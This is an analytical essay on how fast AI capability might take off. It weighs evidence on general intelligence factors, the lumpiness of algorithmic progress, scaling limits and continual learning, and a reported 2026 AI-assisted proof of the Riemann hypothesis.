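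Krakauer reports that the factor has weakened as developers have turned to models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

None of this shows what causes the factor. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, the abilities really are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest. These models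 were good at multi-step computer tasks but unexceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests that heavy investment in one skill did not carry over to the other.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people, as Krakauer explains. One side treats the general factor as a real capacity that causes the correlations between test scores, and the other treats it as a statistical summary of them. Godfrey Thomson argued for the second view in 1916. Suppose there are *N* unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test draws on a random fraction *p* of them. Each test uses *pN* skills, and any two tests share about *p²N*, so their scores correlate at *p²N/pN = p*. If every benchmark drew on a random 73 per cent of one large stock of unrelated skills, the correlations would match Epoch AI's median without any core. Hanson's picture therefore predicts a general factor about as well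 as Byrnes's does.

The factor is an even poorer guide to the core Byrnes has in mind. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate AI models on 18 abilities defined in advance, point out that factor analysis can only detect abilities that vary between the models tested, so it misses any that all of them have or all of them lack. Byrnes thinks all language models lack the core of intelligence. If he is right, these studies could not have found it.

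Comparing AI with people reveals differences that comparing models with each other hides. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales rather than one to compare humans and AI, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), similarly observed in spring 2026 that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time. This unevenness is evidence against a human-like core in those models, though Byrnes never claimed that they had one.

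### What each picture implies for takeoff

If ability is mostly accumulated knowledge and skills, each improvement requires more data and compute, and people other than the developers can watch abilities grow. Takeoff would then be continuous, but it could still be fast, because once AI systems can gather data and build training tasks themselves, many copies could add skills in parallel.

If intelligence has a simple core, one discovery could raise AI ability in every field at once. But a simple core doesn't guarantee a jump, because a simple method can take a long time to find and can be found in pieces. Greenblatt says that much of what makes language models work would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to work it out. Byrnes agrees that simple things can be hard to find, and compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859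 that was still unsolved when he wrote but might, he thought, have an elegant proof. The comparison helps explain why nobody has found the core yet, but it doesn't show whether the core would be found all at once.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain might combine some 20 innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. The reader argued that evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and AI researchers who found a few of them might get an expensive or mediocre AGI long before a superintelligence. Another reader replied that researchers who copy a finished brain need not follow evolution's order. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that partial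 versions will exist but will do nothing that language models cannot already do, so hardly anyone will notice them.

Takeoff speed also depends on hardware. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero's results that it takes 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. For AI in general, he expects that ten times the compute will raise ability by only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts. If that rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. Reaching that would take about three and a half years at the twentyfold yearly growth in effective compute that his other figures imply.

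That calculation assumes that the first version already uses most of the available hardware. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI could run on one gaming chip, large companies already own enough chips to supply the whole increase within weeks. Greenblatt expects early versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, which would use up much of that spare hardware. So a sudden takeoff requires a simple core, partial versions that achieve little, and a first complete version that needs only a small share of existing hardware.

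Progress in language models could make a takeoff driven by a new algorithm either more or less sudden. As the models improve, a partial version of the algorithm has to do more before anyone pays attention, so its developers could get further unnoticed. But the new system would also have a smaller lead over the best existing AI when it arrived, and would be a smaller jump measured in years of progress.

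## Few deep insights or many small improvements

Even a simple algorithm can take thousands of discoveries to find and make work well, so whether AI advances suddenly depends partly on how big the steps in research are. Lumpiness is the degree to which the value of innovation comes from a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. Hanson thinks high lumpiness would be the main reason to expect one AI project to get far ahead of its rivals, since a single large enough discovery might put it there. He argues that research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, and that computer science, including AI, has followed this pattern so far. He accepts a few exceptions, such as nuclear weapons.

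People who call AI progress lumpy may mean that a few discoveries account for most of the value, that nobody can foresee when the next one will come, or that capability jumps when it arrives. None of these implies the others. Small advances can produce a jump if nothing works until all of them are in place. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first nuclear bomb added nothing to the yield on their own, yet together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. A great discovery can also raise capability gradually, if its benefits grow only as people spend more on using it.

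### A thousandfold gain in three years

Suppose that AI developers make training 1,000 times more efficient over three years, so that the same performance needs a thousandth of the compute. If each improvement is worth 10 per cent, they need

*n = ln 1000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 73*

improvements, one every 15 days, and each is worth 15 days of progress. If each improvement is worth a factor of ten, they need only three, and each is worth a year.

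A team that keeps a 10 per cent improvement secret is 15 days ahead of its rivals. To get a year ahead, it would have to keep about 24 such improvements secret, or a single tenfold one.

The total gain is also harder to forecast when it comes from a few large steps than from many small ones. Suppose the improvements arrive independently and at random, at the same average rates. The number that arrive in three years then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. With 73 small steps expected, one standard deviation either way gives a total gain of about 440-fold to 2,300-fold. With three large steps expected, the range is about 19-fold to 54,000-fold. In that case, 37 per cent of years bring no progress, and 26 per cent bring a hundredfold gain or more.

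AI progress includes both small and large improvements. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. A tenfold improvement equals about 13 successive 1.2-fold improvements. Amodei did not say how often the tenfold improvements occur, which determines how lumpy his company's progress is.

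### The citation test

About ten years after the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness. Hanson replied that one large AI advance, like one unusually large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how large such events tend to be, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test. Larger advances attract more citations, so if research in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) is unusually lumpy, its citations should be too. A paper in *Science* had reported that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines follow the same curve, which is close to lognormal (the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve). Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like the rest, but he had not yet counted the machine-learning papers.

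Even if the prediction were confirmed, it would show only that machine learning is no lumpier than other research, which is already quite lumpy. If the logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.1, for instance, the most-cited tenth of papers collects about 43 per cent of all citations. Citations also reflect attention as well as value, because papers that already have many citations attract more. Hanson himself raised the objection that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would have the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, and suggested using the value of patents as a more direct check.

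### Where the efficiency gains came from

Efficiency studies are more direct still, because they measure how much compute an advance saves. An early study by Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for language models. It uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. The 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which means a yearly efficiency gain of anywhere from 64-fold to about 1.5-fold. A trend line fitted to hundreds of results cannot show whether a few innovations or hundreds produced it, so the smooth exponential of the central estimate is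 weaker support for steady progress than it appears.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern language model, switched one component at a time to an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference in compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but combining the changes gave only 7.9-fold, because the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total under 100-fold, while Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000-fold over the same period.

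They then compared the older LSTM (long short-term memory network) with the newer transformer at a range of sizes. The LSTM reads text one word at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all of today's language models, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. In 2022 researchers corrected the rule that developers had used to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text, and this innovation also mattered more at large scale. The table gives the estimated gains at 2023 compute levels. Because gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

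| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other innovations together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two innovations therefore account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. The estimate is fragile because the 2023 figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a small error in the slope would change them a great deal. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found, and many small improvements could account for part of the difference.

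Byrnes similarly thinks that since 2018, improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have added less than a tenfold gain in total, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a recent program that matches the performance of GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware and 8 from better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also attributes some of the gains to data, and so treats "algorithmic progress" as something of a misnomer.

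A commenter on an earlier version of Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that it leaves out the most important advances. Byrnes puts methods that train a model further after it has learnt to predict text in a separate category, because he doubts that efficiency is the right measure for them. The commenter thinks it is, since a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. One such method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, enabled language models to do advanced mathematics and long programming tasks. Gundlach and colleagues' data stop in 2023, but they cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length was worth about ten times the compute in initial training. That would be another large step, only a few years after the transformer.

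Newer estimates of the overall rate vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, found that between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 per year. A reply to the post objected that two or three models drove the result, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had compensated for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. If so, the figure measures how quickly followers can improve on an inefficient first version. That still matters for takeoff, because whoever reaches a new level first may do so very inefficiently, and others may then match it within a year with much less compute.

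### The transformer as a hard case

Both camps can cite the transformer as evidence. It was one idea, simple enough to describe in a few pages, and on Gundlach and colleagues' figures it was worth more than everything else in the table combined. But its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient in the smallest comparison, about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute, and several hundred times at 2023 levels. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the 77-fold advantage was equivalent to about three years of that growth. This large jump in efficiency caused no comparable jump in what AI could do for the world, since few people had a use for language models in 2017, and most of the benefit arrived over the next several years as developers paid for larger training runs.

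So the transformer is evidence that a few discoveries provide most of the value, but it is little evidence that they transform the world as soon as they are made. Its importance was also hard to foresee, since a design whose advantage grows with compute can show little advantage in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale.

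Their result also makes it harder to project past rates forward. If developers had switched to the transformer and then discovered nothing else, its growing advantage over the LSTM as compute increased would still have looked like yearly algorithmic progress. In one of their examples, the same series of models improves by about 63 per cent a year measured against the LSTM and not at all measured against an ordinary transformer. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, this dependence on compute could support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI algorithms without needing more chips, depending on the rest of the forecaster's model.

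DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits several algorithmic improvements for the lower figure and notes that the most important ones work best at large scale. This supports the continuity camp's expectation that well-funded developers will be the first to benefit from a new idea. The argument fails if the next big idea works well on a few chips, as Byrnes expects.

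### Thirty person-years or several million

Byrnes's guess that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate "seemingly irrelevant" AI from superintelligence is the most extreme claim about lumpiness in the debate. A team of 15 could do that much research in two years. He attributes millions of person-years to *AI 2027*, at least 30,000 times as many, which are possible in that scenario because AI systems do most of the research.

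*Foom & Doom 1* gives several reasons for the low figure. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which brings them close to human knowledge quickly, but Byrnes thinks it is unclear how to take them much further. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, he argues, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems, and more training with the same method would take it past human level. Developers could also give it more neurons than a person has, run it faster, and let copies share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could search some 100,000 published neuroscience papers for the brain's remaining tricks.

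One could reply, as Christiano might, that before the AI reaches human level, developers could use extra size, speed and copying to make up for whatever it still lacks. Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff requires some bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. This argument is weaker than it looks, because developers often discover what limits a system only when they try to improve it. For example, the rule for dividing a transformer's training compute between model size and training text was wrong until 2022, partly because finding the error required a series of very expensive training runs.

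Byrnes accepts that the history of language models is only weak evidence about a different kind of AI. He thinks it supports him where it applies, because researchers got close to the best available efficiency soon after adopting the transformer. He attributes most of the later gains to data and to adapting to ever more hardware, and thinks a brain-like AI would depend much less on either. He also thinks it would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas quickly. All of this relies on his estimate that one gaming chip might be enough. If the new method needed a large data centre, experiments would be slow and expensive, and the figure of 30 person-years would be hard to defend.

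Greenblatt takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a sudden algorithmic advance worth at least two years of progress at about 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20 per cent at any time before AI far surpasses people. These estimates imply that if no such advance comes before automation, the chance of one afterwards is about 11 per cent. He expects that later period to last only months or a few years, so the risk per year rises. More compute, more researchers and AI that does research would all make a breakthrough more likely. He also thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility. His threshold of 400 times the effective compute is close to the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer at 2023 scale, so he is roughly estimating the chance of another advance as large as the transformer, with its full value available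 at once.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a far better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. He replied by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture in mathematics. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, but Byrnes argued that the proof might still be elegant.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rubinstein's checks accepted all of it the next day, but no person had read it through. *After the heroes*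 (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The proof's overall plan is fairly simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sum past that limit, so no such zero exists, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate, whose proof uses long chains of constructions from several advanced areas of number theory.

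On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. A week later Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, briefly derived the hypothesis from the central estimate but did not derive the estimate itself. In Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, the main inequality also depends on 13 unproved assumptions, and the guide refers to the Lean code for what it doesn't prove.

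Byrnes was right that a problem can have a solution that nobody finds for 167 years despite a large reward. It is not yet clear whether the Riemann proof is elegant. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in it, and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997. That doesn't much resemble a single missing insight. The proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine, since Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

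Experts did not expect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, despite earlier partial results. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had made progress on how many of the zeros are known to obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from such methods to the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that in October AI proved a weaker version, which keeps the zeros away from the edge of the region where they can lie. That same month the mathematician Terence Tao predicted further progress around 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters were still expecting one in 2035. There were intermediate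 steps, as Christiano would expect, but they gave people little useful warning.

The enormous proof came before the compact one, which is awkward for Byrnes because it resembles Greenblatt's expectation that the first powerful AI of a new kind will be clumsy and expensive. But the compact proof followed only five days later. If a new kind of AI became 200 times more efficient that quickly, governments and rival companies would have very little time to respond between its expensive first version and the efficient one.

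## Whether today's AI systems are on the path to general intelligence

A new kind of AI can cause a jump in capability only if language models have not already reached the same level. The limits of language models therefore matter to everyone in the takeoff debate, including people who expect another kind of AI to replace them.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the question of whether larger training runs will keep producing better models from the question of whether those improvements are the kind that lead to general intelligence. Models could keep improving without getting closer to general intelligence. Chess engines, for example, have improved for decades, but nobody thinks this has brought them closer to running a company.

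RAND discloses that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting, while its researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Some details are wrong. The text lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he left Meta in 2025. It also describes experts as forecasting whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The source, a panel survey by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked whether AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving one, which is a much easier condition to meet. The two-part split doesn't depend on either detail.

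### Whether scaling still works

Scaling means training bigger models on more data with more compute. Studies in 2020 and 2022 found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, *C*, grows. In its simplest form the relationship is

*error = A · C^(−b)*

where *A* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent from any starting point, and halving the error takes a million times the compute.

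Both sides cite these studies. RAND uses them to show that scaling has worked over several orders of magnitude. *Position* (2026), which expects AGI to come from systems of AI agents rather than one ever-larger model, uses them to show diminishing returns. Both readings are correct, because the error keeps falling but each further reduction takes more resources. The formula also does not predict what a model can do at a given level of error.

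Developers may also run out of training text. RAND cites an estimate that language models will have used up high-quality public human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Partly for this reason, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

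Experts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task that any AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

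Scaling has continued to improve AI systems through 2026, although what developers scale has changed since 2020. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether these improvements lead toward general intelligence.

### What might be missing

Some researchers think today's AI systems lack nothing fundamental. In 2022 a group at DeepMind wrote that scaling up data, compute and model size could produce an agent that handles a large number of tasks and adapts to more with little extra data. As RAND lays out the reasoning, error has so far fallen predictably with scale, and nobody has a principled reason to expect this trend to fail at a particular size. Larger models have also become competent in fields as different as medicine and programming, which suggests that they are learning something general. On this view, AGI needs further scaling and incremental improvements such as letting the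 model use tools and reason step by step. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from breadth to generality, since a system can be good at many things only because its developers trained it on many things.

Others think the current method needs one or two additions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. In a review of the limits of AI as of September 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute listed insufficient reliability and adaptability, and a low capacity for original insight. It found that more compute had driven much of the progress on these limits, but was unsure how much future progress would need new research.

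The most discussed addition is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. A language model stores what it learnt in training in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Developers normally freeze these before releasing the model. Anything it works out afterwards exists only in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, or in notes it can reread. A person who packs groceries every day, in Byrnes's example, gradually develops a feel for what fits where, whereas a language model that did the job for a year would finish with the same weights.

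One remedy is to train the next model on the experience of the current one. A reader of Byrnes imagined a million copies of a future Claude each working for a week, with the results going into the training data for its successor. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long, because he expects the model to make mistakes, absorb them in training and then make further mistakes based on them. His objection has some mathematical support. In the ideal case, training a model on a very large, unfiltered sample of its own output changes nothing, because the model already predicts that output as well as anything can. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and trains on all its attempts, will still solve it one time in ten. If the developer keeps only the correct attempts, training pushes the success rate up towards ten in ten.

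The remedy therefore depends on a way to tell good work from bad. Computers can check proofs and many programs, and models have improved quickly in those fields. Nobody has an equally reliable way to judge a business plan or a new scientific concept, though experiments and human reviewers provide a slower check.

Learning through new model releases is also slow. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) is a forum post by someone who expects a better architecture to replace today's. In a reply, a reader estimated that language models generate text at about 100 times human speed but acquire deep new skills only when a new model comes out, every few weeks or months. The reader concluded that language models could fully automate the training of their successors and still improve too slowly for a takeoff.

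A third group wants to build AI on different foundations. LeCun told reporters that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks language models lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He has said human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. A robot running a version of it learned to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars. So has Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero and wants AI to learn entirely from its own trial and error. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher,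 compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven, and wants to add symbolic reasoning.

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models will fall short of general intelligence, but his reason is closer to Silver's. He thinks brains get most of their ability from reinforcement learning and planning, while language models get most of theirs from imitation.

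Experiments on whether language models form an internal model of the world have had mixed results. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. A later experiment trained models to give turn-by-turn directions in New York City. The directions were nearly flawless, but the map researchers recovered from the models was full of impossible routes. So language models can form a picture of the world from text, but they may predict well even when that picture is badly wrong.

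*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* presents the strongest version of the case against language models. It claims that they have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability. The claim about data efficiency is the easiest to defend. Florida requires learner drivers to practise for 50 hours, perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. However, Waymo's system is not a language model, and a teenager has spent years looking at roads before starting to drive.

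### What AI researchers think

The most widely quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025), of whom about 67 per cent worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

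The survey is good evidence that academic researchers doubted pure scaling in early 2025, but weaker evidence for LeCun's position. Someone who thinks language models need only continual learning to reach AGI would also have answered "unlikely", so the 76 per cent includes people who expect AGI to be a modified language model. The survey also predates all the 2026 results. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent but was asked when AGI would come, not how. Its median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent and, assuming it arrives, gave 2050 as the middle estimate.

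### What the answer means for continuity

The route to AGI and the shape of takeoff are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Continuous takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models lead to AGI** | Current trends continue, and people see each stage. Byrnes thinks that nearly all AI safety researchers assume this. | A model crosses a threshold that the trends did not show, for example by becoming able to redesign itself, as Yudkowsky has suggested. |
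| **Another kind of system leads to AGI** | The successor starts out crude and expensive and improves in stages. Greenblatt expects this if language models fall short. | The successor does little of note until it is nearly complete, then quickly passes human level. Byrnes expects this. |

If language models lead to AGI, today's systems are its direct predecessors, and forecasters can extrapolate from measurements of them. If another method replaces language models and leads to AGI instead, those measurements may not help predict when that method will arrive or how fast it will improve.

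Greenblatt replies to Byrnes that his own expectation of a continuous takeoff mostly doesn't come from language models. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models will have been the main route. He includes systems that start as language models and then learn tasks by reinforcement, and he uses AGI to mean AI that can fully automate AI research. He guesses 30 per cent for superintelligence reached basically by scaling language models. He calls these views poorly considered, but can't easily imagine the 65 per cent estimate rising above 90 or falling below 30.

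His main reasons are that crude versions come before good ones and that the first ones will need a great deal of hardware, and both apply to any method. Experience with language models adds to his confidence because it shows how fast AI methods have tended to improve, which he thinks is some evidence about future methods too.

These figures are consistent with his 10 per cent chance of a two-year jump before AI can fully automate AI research. The 65 per cent leaves 35 per cent for routes other than language models. Even if every such jump came from those routes, they would involve a jump only about 29 per cent of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.35). This is approximate, since only the 65 per cent figure assumes AGI before 2035. Byrnes would put the proportion near 100 per cent. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the bottom row of the table, and settling whether language models scale to AGI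 would resolve only part of it.

One commenter wanted to bring Greenblatt's date forward to 2030 or 2032, because by then the growth of compute will have to slow until manufacturers build new chip factories, and good training text will be scarce. If language models have not automated AI research by then, the commenter thinks people should become much more confident that AGI needs a new paradigm. The commenter also expects continual learning to work badly at first and improve gradually, but its usefulness to jump. Where mistakes are costly, a firm must pay people to check an AI's work until the AI is almost perfectly reliable, and can then stop paying all of them at once.

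Scott Alexander defends continuity in a different way in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The usual formula for the chance that it ends within the next *x* years is

*x / (t + x)*

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the chance of an advance as large is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 50 per cent within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in about five years. He adds that developers will look for a new paradigm only when the old one stops turning compute into results. He expects progress to resume where language models left off, at the same rate.

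The calculation uses only the age of the current method, so it is best read as a warning against assuming that a new paradigm is far away. The claim that progress will resume at the same rate is harder to accept. Alexander says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the hardware to give a new method enormous compute immediately. If so, the main reason the transformer's benefits arrived gradually is gone, and a successor could gain in months what the transformer gained in years. That would be much closer to Byrnes's view than to Christiano's.

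Language models might also invent their own replacement. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* gives this a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up model might solve continual learning "because it's a researcher", though he doesn't expect this soon. RAND describes sceptics who believe current systems lack the creativity to make such a discovery. If language models can make it, trends in their research ability would help predict when the successor will arrive, but not how capable it will be.

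### What the results of 2026 show

Many experts thought solving a famous open problem was a good test of whether language models can do anything new. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert put the chance of AI solving or substantially assisting with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 60 per cent. A quarter of experts put it at about 81 per cent and another quarter at about 30. Many panellists with low forecasts argued that language models were fundamentally unable to do it. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved in November 2026.

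People who extrapolated from trends also expected less. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that by 2030 AI could help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. The next month Marcus (2025), a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, called anyone who expected the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional". He cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that AI agents were not close and that AGI was a decade away. Within a year agents were completing software tasks that take a person a day or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours.

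The failures are less dramatic and mostly occur on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* gives a small example. Its author was surprised to learn that no arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make sunlight heat an object beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, and asked one of OpenAI's models for other results as simple and surprising. The model gave ten examples, but the author had already guessed the answers correctly, and several more attempts were no better. This was one person's informal test, but of a skill that models have had little chance to practise. Transformer likewise reported in mid-2026 that models still struggled with open-ended situations that have no clear right answer.

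Novelty is hard to judge even when a model succeeds. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, reported that its system had designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and thought the resulting design looked similar. But scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so neither system necessarily invented anything.

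Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In an interview in early 2026, he said that the word had never been right, because it implies that they stop improving on every axis, and even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the human brain on certain axes. He also admitted that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would have expected less of them.

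Byrnes puts the most weight on the open-ended building of new concepts on top of other new concepts. He allows that a language model might invent an important mathematical idea, but he doubts that it could then absorb the idea, work with it for months and build a field on it, because the growing body of knowledge would have to fit in the context window. He thinks that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world but no new training data, would not invent science and technology as humanity did. A more practical test would compare Claude with the inventor of a complicated programming language developed privately for a year. Byrnes guesses that the inventor would still use the language better.

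The Riemann proof is a difficult case for this claim. Its first version was almost certainly far too long for a language model to take in at once, and its later steps depend on long chains of earlier ones. Claude and the mathematician working with it built on this new material without changing the model's weights, apparently by keeping the results in files. But a proof checker verified every step, so mistakes could not pile up as Byrnes predicts. The proof shows that language models can extend existing ideas much further than most people expected. It is weaker evidence that they can found a new field, because it seems to contain no new kind of mathematics.

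Each position also ruled out certain results in advance, though some ruled out more than others. If models had stopped improving on difficult tasks despite much more compute, that would have counted against the view that scaling is enough, but this has not happened. People who think that one or two additions are needed would have been surprised by a complete stall, or by models that learnt on the job without any change to the method. Neither has happened, so the events of 2026 have not contradicted their view, but few results would have.

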